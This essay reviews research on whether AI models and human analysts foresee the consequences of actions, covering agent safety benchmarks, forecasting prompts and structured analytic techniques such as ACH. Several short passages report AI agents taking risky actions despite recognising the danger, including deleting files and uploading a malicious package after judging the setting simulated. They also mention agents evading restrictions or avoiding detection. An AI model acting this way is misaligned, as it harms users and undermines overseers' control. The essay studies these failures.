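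The reminder told models to "be aware of potential consequences, such as environmental harm or legal violations" and to warn users about them. It worked well, but it named the kind of harm the test covered. A council that doesn't yet know what could go wrong can't write such a specific reminder. Every request in the test had a hidden harm, so the test doesn't show how often the models would give needless warnings.

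The models' warnings seemed to depend more on the topic than on the consequences of the action. The models warned often when users asked about buying or hunting a protected animal, and much less often when they asked about feeding one or watering a protected plant. When users gave a picture instead of a name, the models rarely warned them, even if they had recognised the species. A question about rents contains few words that suggest danger, so a model that relies on such words might give no warning.

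Warnings can also vary from one attempt to the next. *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2025) tested whether models notice dangers in what they observe without being asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best of 36 models, noticed 64% of the dangers described in text, but leading models missed 45% to 55% in repeated trials. Yuan et al. attribute the misses more to unstable reasoning than to missing knowledge. Each stage of the three-stage test should therefore be run several times, because a single correct answer may be luck.

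### Recognising a danger and causing it anyway

The agents that Tang and colleagues tested recognised almost every risk when asked but seldom acted safely. The study also had an intermediate test, which helps show where the failure occurs, and all three tests used the same 328 cases. In one case, a user with a nearly full disk asked for help, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they were important.

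In the first test, the models read a short summary of the case and said whether the action was risky. In the second, they answered the same question after reading the full record of the user's instructions and the agent's actions. In the third, they took over as the agent just before the risky step. The average pass rate was above 98% with the summary, 78% with the full record and 13% when the models had to act. The models missed some risks among the details of a real case, but the pass rate fell further when they had a job to finish. Stronger models did not have a smaller gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it.

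The gap is probably smaller on ordinary tasks, because the researchers built the tests from runs in which agents had already done something risky. Of the 934 original runs, 524 contained a risky action, and even those took place in scenarios designed to be hazardous.

Written safety guidelines raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate from 18% to 55%. Having a second copy of the model check a summary of each proposed action raised it to 80%. In both cases, the agent's helpfulness score also rose from 0.99 to about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. The second copy had no extra information, so the original agent had most of the knowledge it needed but did not apply it.

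### Agents that can see the outcomes

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether poor predictions are the only problem by giving agents access to accurate ones. The agents were nine models that can read images, and their tasks included pushing boxes around a maze, finding a location and moving objects with a robot arm. Before acting, an agent could try any action in an exact copy of its environment, as in the paired simulation runs.

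Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for two. GPT-5 improved from 47% to 48% and used the simulator in only 21% of tasks. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every task and dropped from 35% to 27%. When the researchers made agents simulate before acting, the results were even worse. Some agents kept replanning without making progress, and others simulated only their first idea to confirm it.

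Part of the loss may occur simply because the published procedure counts simulated steps toward the same limit as real ones, which leaves an agent that looks ahead with fewer steps in which to act. The researchers did not test Claude or Gemini, and the models they tested are now old.

Chen and Chen (2026) found in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* that accurate foresight can help when a program handles more of the task. They studied a common technique in which a model predicts the result of each possible action before choosing one. Their agents played a text game set in a house, where a typical task is to find a CD and look at it under a lamp. A planning program can calculate the shortest solution, so every choice is clearly right or wrong.

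A model rated four possible actions at each of 1,590 decisions. The researchers changed only the note beside each action. The table shows how often the top-rated action was correct.

| Note beside each action | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Outcome imagined by the model | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
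| True outcome | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| True outcome of a different action | 56.2% | 74.5% | 74.2% |

The neutral text is a placebo, used to check whether extra text alone improves the choices. The true outcomes show how much perfect foresight one step ahead would help. They raised accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, and swapping them between actions lowered it, so the models were clearly using the notes. But the outcomes the models predicted themselves helped no more than the placebo.

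Llama's notes were often wrong. In one case, the agent was at a bin where it had just seen the CD. It predicted that going to the bin would reveal the CD, and rated this useless move above picking the CD up. The larger models predicted the results of failed actions more accurately, but mostly when they already gave those actions the lowest rating.

Imagined outcomes helped over full games. Qwen won 81.3% of 134 games when it rated actions without notes, 90.3% with notes on imagined outcomes and 88.8% with notes on true ones. But when it followed a note that placed the object it needed somewhere new, the object was there only 32% of the time. Notes that made no predictions and only repeated what the agent had last seen in each place raised the success rate to 87.3%, two-thirds of the gain from imagined outcomes. The remaining three percentage points amount to four games. Much of the benefit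 therefore seems to come from reminding the agent of facts it already had, such as which shelves it had searched.

This explanation fits Gemma less well. Imagined outcomes raised its success rate from 70.9% to 76.9%, but the reminders raised it only to 72.4%. Gemma also won 77.6% of games when it acted on its first choice and skipped the ratings.

The council could easily misread a similar improvement. If a model gives better advice after listing the effects of the cap, the list may have helped only because it mentioned the shortage of inspectors again. For a fair comparison, the council could give one copy of the model its own predictions, another a restatement of the facts about the city, and a third the predicted consequences of an unrelated plan.

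*Beyond Reactive Safety* describes a method in which a model writes chains of events that might follow from its advice, describes how they would affect different groups of people, and then revises the advice. When GPT-4o-mini did all of these steps, its revised answers beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning in 71% of comparisons on one safety test and lost in 23%. The method also beat debates between copies of the model, so extra computation alone probably does not explain the gain. But without a further control, these comparisons cannot show whether the gain comes from accurate foresight or from a useful reminder to be careful.

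### Recommendations judged by what happened next

A backtest can cover decisions as well as event forecasts. In *ForeSci*, Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems 500 questions about what AI researchers should do next, such as which of several projects a team should start first. The systems could consult only papers from before a cutoff in late 2025. The researchers then compared the systems' answers with targets based on papers published after the cutoff.

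Four models answered alone and as part of three kinds of research agent. On average, using an agent raised agreement with later research only from 0.62 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate estimate of how persuasive human reviewers would find the answers rose from 0.60 to 0.65. One agent supported its answer well with evidence but ranked a project on testing robots and similar systems last because the tools for it were immature. The reference answer ranked it first for the same reason. As in the Nigerian strike forecast, finding the relevant fact did not ensure that the model drew the right conclusion.

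The researchers then added a check between collecting the evidence and making the decision. For questions about what was holding a field back, the agent had to separate causes from symptoms before answering. Checks of this kind raised agreement with later research by 0.028, a small gain that was probably not due to chance.

The targets in *ForeSci* record where the field went, but they don't show whether a decision would have succeeded, since a team might do best by working on a problem that everyone else neglects. Nobody carried out the advice either, so *ForeSci* tests whether models can anticipate other researchers' choices more than whether their recommendations have good results.

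Field trials can measure those results. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* describes a trial of 640 small-business owners in Kenya that ran from May to November 2023. Half, chosen at random, could ask a business adviser based on GPT-4 anything over WhatsApp. The others received a training guide.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the paper on the trial, reports that the adviser had no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The weaker businesses more often acted on generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise, which raised costs and reduced margins without bringing in enough customers.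 The stronger ones chose ideas that suited them, such as selling cold drinks to people waiting at a car wash.

A price cut predictably lowers margins, and GPT-4 could probably have said so if asked, but the trial did not test this. The adviser may have foreseen the problem without mentioning it, known too little about each business, or given a warning that the owner ignored. Researchers could separate the first explanation from the others by running the three-stage test on the saved conversations.

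In a larger and more recent trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the United Kingdom to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either their hobbies or a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% said they had. But the well-being of people who had discussed a problem was no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies.

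The trial had no group that went without a conversation, so the advice might have been better than nothing. A few weeks is also too short to judge a change of career, and a general measure of well-being cannot show whether a particular plan worked. But if people follow advice this readily, they may not notice a consequence that the model leaves out.

Other studies don't observe what happens to people who follow the advice. In a University of Oxford trial, nearly 1,300 people chose what to do in written medical scenarios, so their choices didn't affect anyone's health. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research on how following a model's advice would affect a person's finances over a lifetime. The advice would bring saving and spending closer to what standard economic models recommend, but it adjusted poorly to sudden changes in income, which good financial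 advice has to allow for.

### Why foresight may go unused

One explanation is that training rewards immediate approval. People usually rate a model's answers right after reading them, and *Beyond Reactive Safety* argues that these ratings miss harm that appears later. The best evidence is Liang and colleagues' experiment with simulated shoppers, in which delaying the rating until after the purchase improved the advice.

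Another explanation is that models interpret the task too narrowly. If the council asks how to slow rents, the model answers that question and treats everything else as outside it. The reminder about environmental harm and the safety guidelines for agents both produced large improvements, which shows that the models could do better without new training. But a reminder can make up for a bad habit whatever its cause, so these improvements do not rule out the first explanation. Tang and colleagues suggest a related cause, that developers do most safety training in conversations and the lessons carry over poorly to agents. They did not test this.

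A third explanation is that models have little experience of what happens after a task. An agent's training usually ends when a program marks the task as complete, before any investigation, customer anger or loss of access that might follow.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a real public software repository. The model recognised that this would be an attack if its surroundings were real, but concluded that they were simulated. It may have given the consequences too little weight, or it may simply have misjudged its situation, since the testers had told it that it was in a simulation and had accidentally connected it to the internet.

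### A proposal to train on the aftermath

A proposal from August 2026 would extend training examples past the end of the task. If an agent got around a restriction to finish its work, the example might continue with someone discovering this, investigators reconstructing what happened and the operator removing the agent's access. In other examples, nothing significant would happen. The mix would have to be realistic, because a model trained only on disasters would learn to expect them.

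The model would have to forecast these events, and training would reward it for accuracy rather than for expressing concern. Otherwise it could learn to sound worried without changing what it does. The hope is that, with enough practice, it would consider later effects without being reminded.

Nobody has yet reported results from such training, and the proposal lists several ways it could fail. A model may already foresee the consequences and ignore them, in which case better forecasts would not help. If the forecasts influence its decisions, it may learn to exploit their errors. A model with harmful goals could also use better foresight to avoid being caught.

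Even if a model's behaviour improved, the improvement might not come from learning what actions lead to. Chen and Chen cite two studies of agents trained to predict their environments, in which much of the gain remained when researchers replaced the correct predictions with mismatched or meaningless ones. A test of the proposal should therefore train two copies of a model, one on what followed each action and the other on the same continuations attached to the wrong actions. If both copies improved equally, learning what followed each action would not explain the improvement.

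Developers would also find it harder to train a model to advise a council than to train an agent to do computer tasks. A company can find out within hours whether an agent deleted the wrong files, but the effects of a rental cap take years to unfold, and few cities have recorded them in detail. Developers could simulate the missing data, but the model would then also learn the simulator's mistakes about how owners react.

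## What experiments show about structured techniques in human analysts

Several of the models in the previous section gave better advice after a reminder or a check, so a fuller procedure might help more. Intelligence agencies have long hoped that procedures would help people too, and they teach their analysts structured analytic techniques, which are fixed written steps for exposing assumptions and alternatives. Researchers have tested some of these techniques in experiments, mostly analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).

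### The biases behind the techniques

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report by Artner, Girven and Bruce from the research organisation RAND, lists four biases that the techniques should reduce. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to play down the rest. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a first impression. Mirror imaging is the assumption that foreign leaders would act as we would in their place. Groupthink is a preference for agreement that discourages other views.

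Structured techniques gained support after American agencies failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and wrongly concluded, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An American law of 2004 required analysts to use the techniques. But the dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* includes a survey of 80 analysts at one agency, and one in three reported never using them.

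Agencies adopted the techniques mostly because they seemed sensible. In 2014, Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and specialists in analytic methods and found that none of their agencies routinely measured whether the techniques improved the analysis. A common view was that the techniques might not always help but could do no harm.

### The steps of ACH

Richards Heuer, an analyst at the CIA, designed ACH mainly to counter confirmation bias. The guide *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it "a surprisingly effective, proven process". It has eight steps:

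1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Work along each row, rating how consistent the evidence is with every hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the inconsistent ratings for each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
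6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence were wrong or meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future observations that would support or undermine them.

Working along the rows makes the analyst compare each piece of evidence with every hypothesis, including unwelcome ones. In step 5, the analyst ignores supporting evidence because the same evidence can support several hypotheses.

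Suppose the city passed the rental cap a year ago. Thousands of homes have disappeared from the rental websites, and the council wants to know what most of them are now used for. The owners may have found long-term tenants, switched to letting privately to visitors without a licence, or sold to second-home buyers. In the matrix below, ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The figure in brackets is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis were true. ACH doesn't require these probabilities, but we need them for the comparison that follows. All the figures are invented.

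| Evidence | Long-term tenants | Unlicensed letting | Second homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents have not fallen | −1 (0.4) | +1 (0.8) | +1 (0.8) |
| Neighbours still complain of noise at weekends | −1 (0.3) | +2 (0.9) | 0 (0.5) |
| Many doors still have key boxes for guests | −2 (0.2) | +2 (0.9) | 0 (0.5) |
| Inspectors visited ten of the homes and found no paying guests | +2 (0.9) | −1 (0.4) | +2 (0.9) |
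| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−4** | **−1** | **0** |

No evidence counts against second homes, so ACH ranks that explanation first.

### Why Bayes' rule gives a different answer

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update probabilities on new evidence. It multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then scales the results so they add up to 100%. If the four pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, we can multiply the probabilities in each column.

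| | Long-term tenants | Unlicensed letting | Second homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the four probabilities | 0.022 | 0.259 | 0.180 |
| Result if all three start out equally likely | 5% | 56% | 39% |
| Result if they start at 50%, 40% and 10% | 8% | 78% | 14% |

Unlicensed letting comes first either way. The noise and the key boxes are each 1.8 times as probable with unlicensed letting as with second homes, so together they favour unlicensed letting by a factor of 3.24. The inspectors' visits favour second homes by a factor of only 2.25. ACH counts only the visits, because noise and key boxes do not contradict either explanation. The last row adds a base rate, which ACH does not use. It assumes that sales to second-home buyers were the main result in only one comparable city in ten.

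Checking the critical evidence in step 6 would not fully correct this. If the council decided that the inspectors had come on the wrong days and excluded their visits from the evidence, unlicensed letting and second homes would tie at zero. With equal starting probabilities, Bayes' rule would put unlicensed letting at 74%. The difference matters because the council would hire inspectors to deal with unlicensed letting but might tax empty homes to deal with second homes.

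Analysts who agree about the evidence can also reach different conclusions using ACH. Suppose three analysts all think that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against B. An "inconsistent" item scores −1, a "highly inconsistent" item scores −2, and the hypothesis with the score closest to zero is ranked most likely. Every analyst gives A a score of −5. The first labels all three items against B "highly inconsistent" and gives B −6, which makes A more likely. The second uses that label for only two of them and gives B −5, which is a tie. The third uses it for none and gives B −3, which makes B more likely. Their results differ only because some analysts use the stronger label more readily than others.

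### An experiment with 50 British analysts

Despite these arguments about the method, analysts might still do better with it than without it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested this with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. A randomly chosen half took a half-day course in ACH and then used it on the task. The others did the task however they liked and took the course afterwards.

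The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts received 12 clues, such as whether the man practised a religion, and were told how common each trait was in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives the third tribe, the Conda, a probability of 46% and the largest tribe 31%.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) made almost no difference to the analysts' answers. Of those who used it, 36% correctly chose the Conda tribe, compared with 33% of those who did not use it and the 25% expected from guessing. Only three of the 25 analysts who used ACH took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 in the other group.

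Most of the trained analysts did not follow ACH fully. Only five based their conclusion solely on inconsistent evidence, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after ordinary training, which is what matters to an agency. Strict use might still work better, although the worked example suggests that adding up both sides was more sensible.

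After the task, the analysts gave a probability for each tribe. Those who used ACH were off by 26 percentage points on average and the others by 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Randomly chosen probabilities would have been off by 33. The man could belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

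Analysts who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) were much better at judging which clues were informative. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of each clue's value, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But their conclusions were no more accurate. Filling in the ACH matrix may lead analysts to consider the evidence one row at a time and then rely on a crude sum to combine it, which is the harder task.

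One objection is that analysts never receive real intelligence as a table of exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that they see no reason why ACH should help with a messy problem if it doesn't help with a tidy one. I am not fully persuaded, because one purpose of the matrix is to help people keep track of more evidence than they can remember, and 12 clues on a sheet of paper put little strain on memory.

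### Tests with uncertain evidence

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used evidence closer to what analysts see. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases of graffiti, each the work of either a gang member or a street artist. A background check could list one of the two as "likely", and informants were labelled with the standard codes for their reliability and the credibility of their information. About half of the participants used ACH in a software tool.

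Because the evidence was vague, the cases had no correct answers, so Karvetski and Mandel measured whether people's judgments were consistent. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not improve consistency. The six cases formed three pairs with the same structure but different surface details, so people should have given matching answers within each pair. Their probabilities differed by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it (p = 0.051). This is weak evidence of harm, but the difference is in the opposite direction from what one would expect if a fixed procedure made judgments more consistent.

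Participants who used ACH also gave weight to worthless evidence. If an informant is as likely to be wrong as right, the informant's claims should not favour either explanation. In the participants' matrices, such claims still had about 30% of the influence of claims from a perfectly reliable source, so three worthless informants could nearly cancel out one perfectly reliable one. Karvetski and Mandel could not check whether participants who did not use ACH made the same mistake, because those participants filled in no matrix.

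They also describe an earlier experiment by the same two researchers and a colleague. People using ACH treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate pieces of evidence, and pointing out the overlap made this worse. In the rental example, a council could make the same mistake by counting ten newspaper articles about one noisy flat as ten pieces of evidence.

### Whether ACH reduces confirmation bias

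ACH might still be useful if it reduced confirmation bias, as it was designed to do. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, ran the test most favourable to it, using a realistic amount of evidence. Their 24 participants worked for a research company, and half had experience in intelligence analysis. They considered three explanations for an explosion that killed sailors on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. They received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round.

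The experiment measured bias as the correlation between a person's confidence in an explanation and how strongly they thought the next round of evidence supported it. Among inexperienced participants, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The analysts showed less bias than the inexperienced participants even without ACH, so ACH had less bias to correct.

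Each of these four groups had only five or seven people. The people using ACH also rated the evidence as they received it, while the others rated it all at the end, though Cheikes and colleagues found no sign that the delay mattered. Nobody has established what caused the explosion, so less bias did not necessarily mean better answers.

Later experiments were less encouraging. Karvetski and Mandel cite one in which the version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. The experiment used an intelligence scenario based on the case of Iraq's supposed weapons. The possibility that a source was lying had the most effect on people's judgments of credibility.

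In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect. The students could ask six questions from a list of 24, half of which might produce evidence against the suspect and half in the suspect's favour. Some had learned about ACH and the others about biases in general. Both groups preferred the questions that might clear the suspect, so there was no confirmation bias for ACH to reduce. The students also do not seem to have applied the method properly, and only about a third reported using the matrix.

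Experienced analysts may not need much protection from confirmation bias. In a test of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, 66% weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, and 15% relied on contradicting evidence alone, as analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) requires. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their conclusion when the credibility of the evidence changed, but only three of the nine who relied on contradicting evidence alone did.

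Even the layout of the ACH matrix, which puts hypotheses in columns, may be a poor choice. When 161 university staff and students received the same ratings in different formats, those who saw the hypotheses in rows were less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone than those who saw them in columns. The evidence for and against a hypothesis may be easier to combine when it is all in one row.

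A 2024 review found only six experiments that tested ACH. It concluded that the method as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgments and may even reduce it, although some of its parts might be useful. The reviewers advised agencies not to require analysts to train in ACH or use it. The review is not fully independent, because one of its two reviewers had worked on several of the experiments. But Maegherman's and Cheikes's teams worked without that reviewer and did not find a reliable benefit either.

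### Correcting and averaging people's judgments

In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) remain optimistic that agencies could substantially improve their judgments. One way is to correct analysts' probabilities afterwards, without changing how the analysts reason. Suppose an analyst gives four tribes probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%. The smallest change that makes them add up to 100% is to subtract five percentage points from each, giving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%.

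This correction reduced the 50 British analysts' average error from 23 percentage points to 15, a cut of 35%. It also removed nearly all of the difference between those who had used ACH and those who had not. Averaging all 50 analysts' corrected judgments reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below the original. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first three analysts, so an agency would need only a small group.

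These gains look less impressive beside simple alternatives. Giving every tribe 25% would have produced an error of 13.5 points, better than the typical analyst after correction. Repeating the tribes' shares of the population, without using the clues, would have produced an error of 9.5 points, almost as good as all 50 analysts together. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because averages move away from the extremes. But the analysts' average also ranked the tribes better than individual analysts did, while averaging random numbers did not improve the ranking, so the analysts' judgments contained some real information.

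Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) may make it less useful to average people's judgments, because averaging cannot remove a mistake that a technique pushes everyone toward. In the earlier experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, people judged the probabilities both before and after using ACH. The group's average was more accurate before they used it, and the difference grew with the size of the group.

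American analysts have also traded in a secret internal prediction market, whose forecasts were substantially more accurate than conventional reports on the same questions. Conventional reports also usually combine several people's views, through peer review and editing, so how the market combined views may matter more than how many people contributed.

### The case for ACH

The oldest favourable evidence comes from Robert Folker of the US Air Force, who compared ACH with less formal methods among military intelligence analysts in 2000. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that Folker found a "significant advantage" for ACH. Artner and colleagues and Cheikes and colleagues both describe a more mixed result, in which ACH markedly improved accuracy on one of the analysts' two problems but had little effect on the other. Each problem had fewer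 than 20 pieces of evidence.

*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* reviews a random sample from more than 2,000 studies and finds moderate to strong evidence for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view. That conclusion is hard to accept for ACH because, as Dhami and colleagues point out, the early experiments had very small samples, and some had no suitable comparison group or included people in it who already knew ACH. For devil's advocacy, Artner and colleagues cite studies in which it sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred.

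The dissertation also finds that weighting evidence seems to matter more than seeking evidence against a hypothesis, and an experiment with 21 graduate students supported this. The finding fits the British and Dutch results. It suggests that when ACH helps, it may do so despite its counting rule, by making people assess each item of evidence.

A more flexible procedure might keep that benefit. One experiment compared unaided reasoning, a technique with a fixed order of steps, and one that people could adapt to the problem. The adaptable technique led to the best reasoning. Unlike ACH, it had no matrix and let supporting evidence count, so its success supports structured help in general but not ACH.

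ACH could also be used in groups. *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) found much less bias among people working alone or in groups with differing views than in groups whose members agreed from the start. Every group used a shared version of ACH, so the result concerns who should be in a group and cannot show whether ACH helped.

Practitioners also argue that, whether or not ACH improves accuracy, anyone can read a completed matrix, see which evidence the analyst considered, and challenge a rating. The guide to ACH recommends it for controversial issues, where analysts may want an audit trail. Such a record would help a council that has to defend a decision to owners and tenants.

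An audit trail is useful only if it records how the analyst reached the conclusion. Dhami and colleagues found that when analysts used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), their conclusions matched their own revised matrices in only 64% of cases. In the group that did not use ACH, the conclusion matched the earlier working for all 16 people whose notes were clear enough to check. Only one analyst in 25 applied the ACH rating scale consistently. A reader who challenged a rating in the matrix would often be challenging something that had not determined the conclusion.

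Structured techniques may still widen what a report covers. Artner and colleagues read 29 long CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014. Six explicitly used a structured technique, though none openly used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Most of the six relied on scenarios, a check of assumptions or a list of warning signs. They generally covered a broader range of outcomes than the other reports, which tended to assume that current trends would continue. But the analysts were not randomly assigned to use the techniques, and those writing about a more uncertain subject may have been more likely to choose them. Artner and colleagues also did not check which outcomes came about.

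### Imagining that a plan has failed

Even a perfect version of ACH would be the wrong tool for much of what the council needs. It is designed to weigh competing explanations of existing evidence, not to trace what a plan will cause. Its hypotheses must exclude one another, but the consequences of a cap can all occur together. Hotel prices can rise while tax income falls and owners let basements illegally. ACH also starts from a list of hypotheses, so it can't assess an effect nobody has thought of.

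A premortem is closer to the task. Each council member would imagine that it is two years from now and the cap has failed, then write down why. Treating the failure as a fact may make it easier to raise doubts, because nobody has to argue that the plan is bad.

The usual evidence for premortems is a 1989 study of "prospective hindsight", which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. The study measured things like how many reasons people gave and how specific they were, but did not test whether the reasons were right. It therefore does not show that the exercise makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, though management writers often cite it as proof of this. Treating the event as certain also seems to have mattered more than placing it in the past.

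In a later trial, 178 students assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who listed its pros and cons or simply criticised it. Losing confidence is useful if people are overconfident, as planners often are. But a premortem would presumably lower confidence in a good plan too, and the trial did not test whether people became better at telling good plans from bad ones.

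A premortem is a reasonable way for the council to get a longer list of possible failures, but someone would still have to estimate how likely each one is. To test whether premortems improve foresight, a study would score the lists against what happened, using recall and precision, and give a comparison group the same amount of time to think.

### Scenarios and probabilities

According to Artner and colleagues, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book described two experiments in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. A likely reason is that when people consider possibilities one at a time, each seems plausible, and they assign probabilities that add up to far more than 100%, as the British analysts did with the tribes. A vivid story about rental companies buying up licences may make that outcome seem more likely without providing any evidence for it.

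Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson reply that agencies use scenarios to outline several futures a government may face so that it can prepare, not to predict. This is a fair defence of scenarios as a way to identify possible consequences, but a council that can fund only one precaution also has to decide which future is most likely.

Intelligence analysts disagree about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. Some worry that readers will ignore any future that seems less likely. As a compromise, one of the CIA assessments in the RAND sample named the most likely course for a foreign country, described two alternatives, and listed shocks that could change the expected course. Another report, from the National Intelligence Council, assumed that a particular bad event had happened and explained how it could have come about, much as a premortem does. It gave a detailed warning but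 did not estimate how likely the event was.

### Training in forecasting

The best evidence of improved accuracy comes from training people to estimate probabilities. In forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015, randomly chosen participants took a course of about an hour that taught them to start from base rates, average different estimates and watch for common biases. Their Brier scores, which measure forecasting error, were 6% to 11% lower than those of untrained participants, depending on the year.

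The improvement is modest, but the training was short, its effect lasted for months, and it taught people to do what ACH leaves out. Karvetski and Mandel describe a related result with intelligence analysts, who gave probabilities for two possible answers and then had to choose one. Before training, only 53% consistently chose the answer they had rated more probable. After brief training in Bayes' rule, using diagrams that split a population into groups, 83% did.

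Training can also reduce confirmation bias directly. Dhami and colleagues cite a video game that let people make biased choices, then explained their mistakes and gave them feedback. One session reduced the bias for at least two months. They also cite research in which asking people to imagine that the evidence pointed the other way made them less likely to dismiss it.

None of this training has been tested on effects that take two years to appear. Forecasters in the tournaments, like language models in the backtests, answered questions that other people had written, most of which resolved within a year. A trained forecaster would probably give the council a more accurate probability of widespread unlicensed letting, but the tournaments did not test whether they would be more likely to think of basements with no fire exit.

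## Whether structured prompts improve models' foresight

A model can follow a structured technique once the steps are in its prompt, whereas people need training to use one. Researchers have tested dozens of these techniques on models, mostly by scoring forecasts of events. Only a few tests came close to the council's question about the effects of an action.

### From a technique to a prompt

A premortem on the rental cap might become this prompt:

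> It is two years from now. The city capped short-term rental licences at 2,000, and the policy has failed. Give the five most likely reasons. For each one, state who did what, the first sign the council could have noticed, and the probability, as of today, that it will happen. Then revise the plan.

The prompt includes a request for probabilities because an ordinary premortem produces reasons for failure without estimating how likely they are. But a model that has just imagined the cap failing may give the probability of each reason in the futures where the cap fails, while the council needs the probability across all futures. Suppose widespread unlicensed letting happens in 60% of the futures where the cap fails and 10% of those where it succeeds, and the cap has a 30% chance of failing. The overall probability of widespread unlicensed letting is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25, less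 than half the 60% the model may give.

This prompt is a single instruction that the model answers in one response. A multi-step procedure divides the work into steps, each using the result of the one before. For example, the model might list hypotheses, fill in a matrix and then argue against its own conclusion. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a procedure that also records the intermediate results, so that a reader can check how an agent built its forecast. Combining forecasts leaves the model's reasoning unchanged and averages or corrects the probabilities afterwards.

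Tests need to measure the effect of each of these methods separately. A long procedure gives the model more computation and often more information, either of which might improve an answer even if the technique itself doesn't help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that gains may come from retrieval, prompts or aggregation, and recommends tests that remove one component at a time.

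### Thirty-seven instructions for forecasting

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of single instructions in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training cutoffs. The control prompt was a bare request for a probability, and each of 37 other prompts added or changed an instruction. The table shows how some of these prompts changed the Brier score, where a negative change is an improvement.

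| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Premortem | −0.008 |
| Act as a highly accurate superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Earn a tip of up to $100 for a perfect forecast | +0.006 |
| Update a starting probability with Bayes' rule | +0.030 |
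| Propose five answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

With 37 prompts, one or two would probably look helpful by luck even if none had any effect. After Schoenegger and colleagues corrected for this, none of the improvements was statistically significant. A simpler analysis found significant gains for the two base-rate prompts and for one that had the model state a general principle first. That analysis deserves less weight because it treated every forecast as independent, although the same questions and models recur throughout.

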